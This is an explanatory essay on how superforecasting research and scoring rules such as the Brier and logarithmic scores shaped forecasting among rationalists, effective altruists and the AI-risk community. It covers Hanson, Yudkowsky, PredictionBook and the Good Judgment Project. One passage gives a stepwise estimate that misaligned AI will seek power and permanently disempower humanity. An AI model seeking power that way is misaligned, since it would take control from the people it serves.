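# How superforecasting research shaped forecasting in the AI-risk and effective-altruist communities

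## Probability forecasts, how they are scored, and the communities that adopted them

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely an event is, such as "There is a 10% chance that the challenger wins next month's election" or "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." The outcome of the election will be known within weeks, and anyone who makes a few hundred forecasts like it builds a track record that other people can check. The extinction forecast has no such record behind it. Nothing like the event has ever happened, the deadline is more than seventy years away, and nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it came true.

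Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament and showed that some people predict world events with measurable and lasting skill. It called roughly the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Rationalists, effective altruists and people worried about advanced AI, who form overlapping communities, already liked to state beliefs as percentages, and they took the result as support for the habit. They built forecasting websites, published yearly lists of predictions, paid for research, and began asking each other for their p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics reply that the extinction estimates gain credibility from a method nobody has tested on such questions. Some effective altruists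 also complain that years of forecasting have changed few decisions.

### Degrees of belief

The number in either forecast is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Other probabilities come from counting past events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million, based on the record from 1970 to 2007. No such record exists for a war with North Korea, so a forecaster can only report how strongly the evidence leads her to expect one.

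People have long disagreed about whether a degree of belief about a one-off event should be called a probability. Mellers and colleagues list John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the doubters. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, so everything depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. This reply works well for an election. Even if two candidates have never faced each other before, plenty of candidates have trailed by six points with a month to go, and a forecaster can look up how many of them won. The reply works much less well for extinction from AI. One person will look to earlier technologies, none of which killed everybody, and another to what happened to other species when humans arrived, and their starting probabilities will be very different.

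The case for stating forecasts as numbers rests partly on the vagueness of words. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, which makes it hard to show that someone who said it was wrong. Misreadings can also have serious consequences. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy, according to Mellers and colleagues, seems to have understood something more hopeful.

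### Settling the question

A probability forecast can be scored only once everyone agrees on what happened. Tournaments therefore give each question resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the outcome. GJP's volunteers forecast whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012, and whether a foreign military force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of the project's data, gives both questions as typical examples.

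A clear question can still resolve in a messy way. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the probability that government forces would get into a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. GJP's best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then on 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) treat this as a question that could easily have resolved the other way. Trained teams did worse on it than untrained people working alone.

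Questions about AI are harder to define precisely. "Extinction" is clear enough, but "catastrophe" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) are vaguer. Two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be defining it differently.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster has answered a lot of questions and all of them have settled. One thing to check is her calibration: of the things she gave 80%, did about 80% happen? That alone is cheap to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. What she lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. (Statisticians call this "resolution", which has nothing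 to do with resolution criteria.)

The Brier score covers both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts, and its commonest modern form, which appears in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is a mean squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

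A forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the three misses adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.20, and dividing by ten gives her a score of 0.22. That is slightly better than the 0.25 that someone who says 50% every time scores whatever happens, but worse than the 0.21 she would have scored by saying 70% throughout.

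To see where the 0.22 comes from, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. The score then splits into three parts, which the tournament paper by Mellers and colleagues sets out as follows:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − ō)²

variability = ō (1 − ō)

Group k contains nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, a share oₖ of its events happened, and ō is the share that happened overall. The forecaster above has only one group. Her calibration error is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, her discrimination is zero, and the variability, which depends on the questions rather than on her, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Better calibration could improve her score by at most 0.01. To do much better, she would have to give higher probabilities to the events that were more likely to happen. If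 she had given 90% to five events that all happened and 40% to the other five, of which two happened, she would have scored 0.125, with almost all of the improvement coming from discrimination.

Published Brier scores come on two scales, which causes a fair amount of confusion. The original formula in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those on the other scale for yes-or-no questions. In Brier's own example, which matches the one above, it rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 20% each time would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.22.

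GJP used this two-sided version. A 90% forecast scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it did not, where the one-sided formula gives 0.01 and 0.81. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 on GJP's scale in the first week of questions that stayed open for at least a month, but on the one-sided scale 0.25 is the score for always forecasting 50%. The project's leaders have themselves confused the two versions. In the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, they wrote out the two-sided sum for a 60% forecast but gave the one-sided answers, 0.16 and 0.36.

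### The logarithmic score, and what scores cannot do

The main alternative looks only at p, the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(p), averaged over questions

With this sign, lower is again better. The forecaster with ten events at 80% gets 0.64, against 0.69 for always saying 50%, so the ranking does not change. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If someone gives 99% to an event that does not happen, her Brier score on it is 0.98 and her logarithmic score is 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score hardly changes, while the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who bets all his money on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Metaculus, a forecasting website that hosts many AI questions, uses only variants of the logarithmic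 score, according to the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*.

Both scores are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If she believes p and says q, she expects to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when q equals p. Plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, lacks this property: a person who believed 70% would do best by saying 100%. Prizes can undo the good work, though. In a winner-takes-all contest, MacKay notes, people lying second or third near the end have reason to exaggerate and hope for luck.

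A score also means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers. A forecaster who always states the base rate of rain scores 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten and 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, without showing skill in either place. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare them across tournaments. Someone with a good record on elections has shown skill at forecasting elections, but we can't tell from the score whether that skill carries over to AI.

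Forecasts of tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large consequences, are even harder to evaluate. Suppose one person puts the chance of some disaster this year at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is too small to judge the forecasters by, even though their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. It would take about 330 independent questions of this sort, all passing without a disaster, before the evidence favoured the lower figure by twenty to one.

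### Rationalists, effective altruists and the AI-risk community

The rationalists are a community centred on the forum LessWrong and related blogs, whose members want to reason better and act on the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of the earlier blog Overcoming Bias. His essay series, the Sequences, urged readers to hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and to revise them by the rules of probability as evidence came in. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten, followed in 2013. Many rationalists live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Center for Applied Rationality has taught workshops since 2012.

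Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It developed in the 2000s, influenced mainly by the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and took its name in 2011. Global health was clearly its members' top cause in 2015. By 2024, AI risk had caught up, and about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. In the same survey, members on average somewhat agreed that ants are more than 10% likely to have experiences such as pain, a question that suggests they are used to thinking in percentages.

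The AI-risk community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and who work to prevent it. Its institutions predate those of the other two communities. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 under an earlier name, and Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

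These communities overlap partly because they share people and offices. Yudkowsky founded both MIRI and LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality began as a MIRI spin-off, and Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The overlap is far from complete, since many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming and some rationalists reject the EA label.

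### Numbers for events without precedent

People in all three groups had a practical reason to want probabilities for events that have never happened. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety research has to weigh a well-measured benefit against some chance of averting a disaster with no past cases to count. The research may look like the better use of her money if that chance is one in ten, but perhaps not if it is one in a million. Even if she declines to name a number, she will give the money to one or the other, and so act as if she had a rough figure in mind.

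Forecasters often estimate a probability by breaking the question into steps. A forecasting guide on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, illustrates this with forecaster Eli Lifland's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. He gave an 80% chance that advanced, planning AI will be possible by 2100, 85% that there will be strong incentives to use it, 75% that it will be hard to align, 90% that it will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, 80% that this will permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that this disempowerment will count as an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying them gives the overall probability, about 35%.

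Splitting the estimate into six steps makes disagreement easier to locate, because someone who thinks 35% is absurd can say which step she rejects. According to the EA Forum guide, splitting a question also improves accuracy because the noise in the separate estimates cancels out. That claim is more doubtful. Errors cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low, but they compound if all six are off in the same direction. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points, for example, reduces the answer from 35% to 16%. A few months of results would expose such a bias in election forecasts, but no one has a set of resolved questions about AI takeover to check against.

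The history since 2011 therefore leaves three questions. What did the tournament change, given that LessWrong and MIRI were both active before it began? How much can its results tell us about extinction forecasts that run to 2100, when GJP's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days? And have the forecasts helped anyone make better decisions, which was why the donor wanted a number?

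## Rationalist probability norms before the tournament, 1990–2011

When GJP recruited its first volunteers in 2011, writers whom many rationalists read had been telling people to put odds on their opinions for about twenty years, so rationalists did not get the habit of stating probabilities from the project. The earliest of these writers was Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, who wanted scientists to bet on their claims. In *Idea Futures*, Hanson (1996) dates the idea to the autumn of 1988 and says he later found a few earlier authors with similar ideas.

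### Betting on scientific claims

Hanson argued in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that academics win grants and tenure by impressing their colleagues today, and that being proved right in twenty years is little use to someone who has already failed to get tenure. He proposed a market in which anyone could bet on the outcome of a scientific dispute.

Under Hanson's proposal, a bank would sell a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of the two will pay out. Someone who expects a dry day buys the pair, keeps the dry-day coupon and sells the rain coupon. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to make money by buying, which pushes the price up. Hanson wanted newspapers to print such prices for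 scientific questions and treat them as the current state of expert opinion.

Hanson's best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about thirty years before geologists began to take it seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered to stake $1 against $4, a bet worth making for anyone who gives the theory more than a 20% chance. Colleagues who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against it or leave the 20% estimate unchallenged. Hanson also wanted to compute a reputation score from each person's public bets by dividing their current value by what they had cost. This score would have served as a track record, and Hanson proposed it two decades before GJP scored any forecasters.

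The weak point is that somebody has to settle the bets. Hanson suggested that a panel of geologists might rule on Wegener's theory after a century, and expected most traders to have sold their positions long before then, as opinion converged. But he admitted that believing in convergence did not prove that it happens, and asked for historical studies of how often old controversies end in agreement.

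Bets on the questions that interested Hanson's early audience were even harder to settle. Hanson (1992) presented the proposal in *Idea futures*, published in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, people who hope to transcend human limits through technology. He began with questions such as whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, is technically feasible. A bet on cryonics might pay out one day, but a correct bet on human extinction never could, so a trader who believes in the danger gains nothing by pushing the price up to match her belief.

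Real markets in science were slow to arrive, partly because nearly every country except Britain banned them. The bookmaker Ladbrokes and *New Scientist* magazine offered odds on five breakthroughs happening by 2010, which *Gambling on Science* (2005) took as a sign that Hanson's idea had merit. Economists in Stockholm later ran a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, and *gambling can save science* (2015) traces that market to a conversation in a bar about Hanson's paper. Until then, Hanson influenced rationalists mostly through the attitude that people who mean what they say should be able to name the odds at which they would bet on it.

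### What Yudkowsky taught about probability

Yudkowsky wrote much of the Sequences on Overcoming Bias, which Hanson had started in 2006. One of their main themes was that a belief should lead its holder to expect particular things. Someone who believes that a torch's battery is dead expects no light when she presses the switch, and has to reconsider if the torch lights. If she would have held the same belief whatever the torch did, the belief gives her no information about the torch. Yudkowsky wrote that beliefs should "pay rent". The phrase caught on, and *New Year's Prediction Thread (2012)*, which followed similar LessWrong threads for 2010 and 2011, invited the forum to apply it by forecasting the price of gold, medical advances and the future of AGI.

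Yudkowsky also held that a probability describes what someone knows, a view he took largely from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose a dealer puts a card face down. A player who hasn't seen it gives the queen of hearts a 1 in 52 chance, while the dealer, who glimpsed that the card was red, gives it 1 in 26. Neither is mistaken, even though the card is already fixed. This view removes "I don't know" as a common excuse for refusing to give a number, because a probability describes incomplete knowledge.

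The most technical of these arguments is in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), where Yudkowsky rewrites probabilities as odds. A probability P becomes odds of P/(1 − P), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. Odds make it easy to take account of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Yudkowsky's example, someone rolls a die out of sight. A bell rings 20% of the time if the die shows a one and 10% of the time otherwise. The odds of a one start at 1 to 5, and hearing the bell doubles them to 2 to 5, a probability of about 29%.

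Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Yudkowsky measures the result in decibels, ten for every factor of ten in the odds. Moving from 50.2% to 50.3% takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence, while moving from 99.99% to 99.999% takes ten, as much as moving from 50% to 91%. Certainty lies infinitely far along the scale, so no finite amount of evidence can justify it. The logarithmic score likewise gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% that fails. For tail risks, one chance in ten thousand is therefore a very different claim from one in a hundred thousand, though both sound like "almost certainly not".

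### The case against invented numbers

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky advised people not to make up probabilities unless they had some decent basis for them, though readers of those essays might expect him to want a percentage on everything.

Yudkowsky was responding to a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the world. Physicists had published several arguments that it could not. By his account, the speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, model or calculations in the safety paper were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying the two gives at least a one-in-a-million chance of destruction. With nearly seven billion people alive, that is an expected loss of more than 6,000 lives.

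Yudkowsky accepted the verbal argument that the papers might contain a mistake, and that if they did, nobody could say what would happen. He objected to the figures, which no calculation had produced and which made shaky reasoning seem authoritative. He also thought they misled people about what could be done. The speaker seemed to suggest that a bit more analysis would make the collider safe to switch on, but the next paper might also be wrong, and so might the one after that. Yudkowsky would rather have debated the general question of whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument might contain an error. That question would make people think of past experiments and what we would have lost by banning them.

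This rested on Yudkowsky's view that people can sometimes handle uncertainty better without explicit probabilities. A fielder catches a ball without calculating a probability for each place it might land, and would do worse if she tried. A gut feeling about risk may likewise be more useful left as a feeling. Calling a risk "one in a thousand" because it feels that unlikely does not mean that such events happen one time in a thousand. Yudkowsky granted that putting numbers on feelings can expose contradictions between them, but his rule was that numerical probabilities should be derived from other numbers. He wrote "maybe" and "probably" in his own essays, and thought that "40%" and "70%" would look silly there.

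Yudkowsky admitted that a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. A commenter showed that these two attitudes lead to circular preferences. In the commenter's example, a machine picks a number from one to a million and then runs the lottery, whatever the number. Suppose the machine is changed so that on number one, instead of running the lottery, it destroys the world only if the statement about the collider is false. Yudkowsky should welcome that change. He should also welcome the same change for every other number, each with a different statement that he trusts just as much. After all the changes, the machine picks one of a million trusted statements and destroys the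 world if it is false, which by his own estimate is worse than the original lottery.

Yudkowsky saw the inconsistency but chose not to fix it by adjusting a number, because consistent beliefs can still be wrong. That seems fair, but it leaves his readers in an awkward position, since he forbids them in one essay to call the risk zero and discourages them in the other from saying how far above zero it is.

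Hanson disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that most reasoning about social questions has no figures to start from, so the rule would forbid numbers almost everywhere. He would make up a number and revise it as soon as it conflicted with his others, and he thought the real danger was becoming attached to the first guess. Yudkowsky had also provided a little evidence against his own position when he wrote, apparently as a joke, that he was 75% sure the speaker would have made the same argument whatever physicists had published. One reader replied that the figure was useful, because without it he would have guessed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

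### Alexander's defence of rough numbers

Five years later, Scott Alexander took Hanson's side in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He recalls a Center for Applied Rationality tutorial where the instructor asked the class to suppose a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student objected that this was making the number up. When asked whether a sandwich was probably poisoned or probably not, the student wanted to know which sandwich. Alexander argues that even a figure that is wrong by a factor of four is informative, because the computer will probably last the month whether the chance of a breakdown is 5% or 20%.

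Alexander recognized that it is easy to do better than no information, so he compared invented numbers with intuition. His example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women tested have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors say that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of having cancer. The odds start at 1 to 99, and a positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely with cancer as without. The new odds are therefore 8.3 to 99, a probability of 7.8%, which is about a tenth of the doctors' estimate.

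A doctor who has forgotten how common breast cancer is can guess the rate, and if her guess is within a factor of ten, the calculation will still be more accurate than the intuitive answer of 80%. If she guesses 10%, ten times too high, she gets 48%, which is badly wrong but closer than 80%. If she guesses 0.1%, ten times too low, she gets 0.8%, and her error is again slightly smaller than the intuitive one. To calculate 80%, she would have to believe that about a third of the women tested have cancer.

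The example is good, but it does not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. The doctor invents only one of her three numbers. Researchers have measured the other two, and she knows from experience that most women do not have breast cancer. In the collider argument, the speaker invented both numbers, and nobody has a collection of failed safety papers from which to estimate how often such failures end the world. Yudkowsky wrote that any numerical basis is likely to be better than a vague feeling, so he could have accepted the doctor's calculation and still rejected the speaker's.

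This does not undermine Alexander's broader point that an invented number only has to be less bad than intuition, which can be wildly insensitive to scale. He cited an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. But he also accepted that arithmetic with invented numbers can persuade a person to give everything she owns to a crazy cult that promises enough, a mistake that ordinary intuition avoids. He therefore wanted to see both the calculated answer and the intuitive one before deciding.

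His readers had two worries that come up again in later arguments about AI. James Goulding pointed out that a listener who hears "0.05" will assume it came from a technical manual or an expert, whereas one who hears "fairly unlikely" will understand that the speaker hasn't looked into it. A 50% based on a thousand coin tosses also looks the same as a 50% based on ignorance, though new evidence should shift the second far more. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up. Another commenter said that people who invent inputs should also try different ones to see whether the conclusion changes. A third thought this would discourage people from using numbers at all, and suggested distrusting any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below one in ten thousand. That rule would mean distrusting the collider argument, which depends on a probability of one in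 a million.

### PredictionBook

People who make up probabilities can check how good they are by keeping a track record. In October 2009, Tricycle Developments, the company that hosted LessWrong, launched PredictionBook for this purpose. Users entered a statement, a date and a probability. Others could add their own estimates, and after the date passed, someone marked the statement right or wrong. The site then showed each user their calibration. It accepted only whole percentages, so people who were more than 99.5% sure entered 100%, although Yudkowsky had argued against assigning that probability to anything.

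Yudkowsky (2009) announced the site in *Track your calibration*. He expected users to have trouble thinking of good short-term predictions and to be discouraged by their results. He hoped that rationalists would keep going by challenging each other to record their disagreements.

In one month of 2011, only four people visited the site more than ten times, while LessWrong was getting about 140,000 visitors a month. After seeing these figures, the developers put their effort elsewhere. One of the four was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had joined in July 2010 and looked after the site's content. In *Prediction Markets*, Branwen puts his own total at more than 1,628 predictions and the whole site's at a little over 4,258.

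Branwen's method helps settle the dispute over invented numbers because he tried to start with a count. In 2011, someone with Fukushima fresh in mind might have given a 60% chance of another nuclear accident as bad as Chernobyl or Fukushima before the end of 2020. Branwen noted that there had been two such accidents in about forty years, or one every twenty, which suggests roughly 40% for a period of nine years. He would then adjust for safer designs, plant closures and ageing reactors. These adjustments are still guesses, but they start from the rate of past accidents.

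He thought he had been overconfident when he gave probabilities of 95% or more and underconfident between 60% and 90%. He also found that most of his beliefs were too vague for anyone to judge. He calls these lessons subjective, and the experience of one unusually dedicated user is limited evidence of how practice affects other people. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a later analysis that draws on the site's records, found that newer and less dedicated users tended to be overconfident, and found only weak evidence that people improved as they made more predictions. The apparent improvement could instead be due to poor forecasters giving up.

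### How well calibrated were they?

Most people never check how their predictions turned out. *Calibrating our Confidence*, a blog post from August 2011, points out that memory is a poor substitute for a written record because we remember the predictions that came true and forget the rest. The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops came later. Alexander's story about the sandwich illustrates the kind of thing the Center taught, but it doesn't show whether students became more accurate. The closest thing to a test of the wider community is the LessWrong survey, which Alexander first ran in 2009. It had 166 respondents that year and 1,090 in 2011, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*.

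The 2011 survey asked when Isaac Newton published his *Principia*, and how confident people were that their answer was close. *2011 Survey Results* reports that they were 34.3% confident on average and that 41.9% of them were right, so as a group they were slightly underconfident. People who gave themselves more than a 50% chance were well calibrated on the whole, but 28.6% of those who claimed to be 100% sure were wrong, a worse record than people who said 90% to 99%.

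A year later the result was the opposite. The question was when Thomas Bayes was born, and only 17% of those who gave themselves about a 50% chance of being right had the correct answer. People who had been on LessWrong for at least two years and had earned a fair number of votes from other users did no better. Alexander called the results atrocious.

Neither result is very informative, because a thousand people answering one question is still a test on one question. As a respondent objected in the discussion of *2012 survey results*, everyone will seem overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks and underconfident on one that is easier than it looks. People probably guessed too late a date because Bayesian statistics feels modern. A later survey asked ten questions, and its results supported the objection. Respondents were badly overconfident about the best-selling video game,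 where 7% were right against an average confidence of 22%, and underconfident about Barack Obama's home state. Across all ten questions they were overconfident by about four percentage points, which is respectable, but the questions tested trivia rather than forecasting.

The 2011 survey, which tested respondents' calibration with a date from 1687, also asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The average answer was 67.6% and the median 80%. About one respondent in six named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most. So rationalists were already giving percentages for the end of civilisation before GJP had reported any results.

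By then they had a detailed argument for stating probabilities and a website for scoring them, which a handful of people used, but no evidence from outside the community that the practice makes anyone more accurate. The best-known research gave reason for doubt. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* examined more than 28,000 predictions by some 284 experts. It found that very simple models could beat the experts and that the experts did not learn from their mistakes. If professionals did not improve with experience, amateurs had little reason to expect that they would. Tetlock's new project would test whether training and practice could help, and several LessWrong users, including Branwen, signed up.

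## The tournament and its reception, 2011–2016

LessWrong readers heard about the tournament in August 2011, when one of them posted a call for volunteers from the Good Judgment Project (GJP). GJP was one of five research groups competing to forecast world events in the tournament, which was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a funder of research for the US intelligence agencies. Volunteers would answer about 100 questions a year and receive $150 and a measure of their own accuracy. The user who posted the call asked, "Could that be any more LessWrong-esque?" about its recruiting text, which said that everyone makes forecasts all the time and almost nobody keeps score.

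Volunteers described the project in the comments. The entry survey included a calibration test, personality questions and what looked to one of them like a full IQ test. Another answered every question on the night the tournament opened, many of them at 50%, and copied the forecasts into PredictionBook so that they would not be stuck on GJP's site. A third got 63% of the answers right on a practice quiz, with an average confidence of 74%. This volunteer was almost as confident in the wrong answers (73% on average) as in the right ones (75%).

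In 2012 a second post invited readers to join for the new season. About 2,400 forecasters had been divided into eight experimental groups, and the writer had come first in one of them but expected "to regress towards the mean". Another volunteer had finished second on a team that dropped off the team leaderboard. People who did well had more reason to post, so these accounts can't show whether LessWrong readers forecast better than other volunteers.

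In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation at the effective altruism conference EA Global, Tetlock said the project owed a great deal to Jason Matheny of IARPA, the tournament's sponsor, and described Matheny as linked to the EA community. IARPA funded the tournaments on a scale that Tetlock was not used to. Tetlock's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had been a GJP forecaster.

### Skill that lasted

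*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that GJP "consistently outperformed" its rivals in the first two years. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best algorithms scored 60% better than the plain average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone, and 40% better than the other research teams. These percentages are reductions in the Brier score, which measures average squared error.

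Rationalists cared most about the finding that the same people kept forecasting well. Kokotajlo (2019) collected the figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

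A correlation of 0.65 still leaves much room for luck. On that figure alone, someone two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better the next. Yet *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group did not slip back toward the average in either of the next two years. Part of the explanation may be that GJP gave them a flattering title and put them in teams with each other. Either could have improved their scores enough to hide any decline. The skill was real, but their later scores reflect both skill and special treatment. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how well superforecasters would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

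### Training, teams and updating

GJP randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, which makes training the best-tested of its methods. The module taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several opinions and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that, although the module took less than an hour, it improved Brier scores by a modest 6% to 11% over the control group in a four-year series of tournaments.

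Some of the trained forecasters' advantage may have come from extra effort. They returned to their questions more often, and in the third year they made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for the untrained. Frequent updating could improve scores because GJP scored people for every day a question stayed open. Suppose a question asks whether a government will fall within 100 days, two people start at 20%, and the government survives. One never updates and scores 0.04 every day on the one-sided Brier scale, where lower is better. The other lowers her forecast steadily to zero as the deadline approaches and averages about 0.013, using no new information except the date. A LessWrong volunteer noticed in 2011 that many participants had missed this and were treating forecasts as "fire and forget". Kokotajlo judged that the training also improved accuracy directly, apart from the extra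 updating.

Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, written with the journalist Dan Gardner, made the much bigger claim that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. The economist Bryan Caplan singled out this claim in his Econlib review. Kokotajlo searched for the data behind the comparison and for an explanation of how anyone had measured the trait, and found neither. The published studies do support the weaker claim that people who updated more often were more accurate.

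Tetlock and colleagues credit teams and prediction markets with an improvement of roughly 10% over working alone, and better recruitment and training with about 10% each. Their statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35% over a plain average. This was the largest single gain, but individual readers could not reproduce it by changing how they think, because the methods combine forecasts from many people.

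The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. At EA Global, Tetlock explained the last step with an example from the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Five advisers each tell the director of the CIA that there is a 70% chance bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they have all read the same report, the answer should stay at 70%. If each has separate evidence and would otherwise have said 50%, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together the five give odds of about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%. Real crowds fall somewhere between these two cases. GJP turned 70% into about 85%, which is what two advisers with separate evidence would justify. Tetlock said the method won the tournament but "did occasionally crash and burn". One expert told Kokotajlo that later data made its success look like a fluke.

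This was awkward for a community that had learned from Hanson to look to markets. Tim Minto, a member of one of the teams, wrote in a comment on Econlib that in the final year GJP put 130 superforecasters into ten teams and another 130 into a market, and that the teams' combined forecasts did better. He recalled that three ambiguous questions could account for the whole difference, but another superforecaster checked the scores and replied that the teams had done better on 111 questions and worse on 24. The market used play money, so the result doesn't settle how teams would compare with a large market with real stakes.

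### The tested range

GJP's findings apply most securely to the kinds of question and the time horizons on which it measured accuracy. Most of the questions concerned politics, conflict and economics, such as the price of oil or whether Zimbabwe would change its leader. IARPA wrote them so that anyone could tell afterwards what had happened. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA also picked questions for which a sensible first estimate was between 10% and 90%, which would exclude most tail risks.

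The tournament's questions had short time horizons. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes them as running from a few weeks to several months. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which covers 888,328 of the project's forecasts, the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. About one in eight was a "lay-up", the paper's term for a near-certain forecast made in the last two weeks. Tetlock told EA Global that the longest questions ran for 18 to 24 months and most for a year or less. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but both horizons are under a year.

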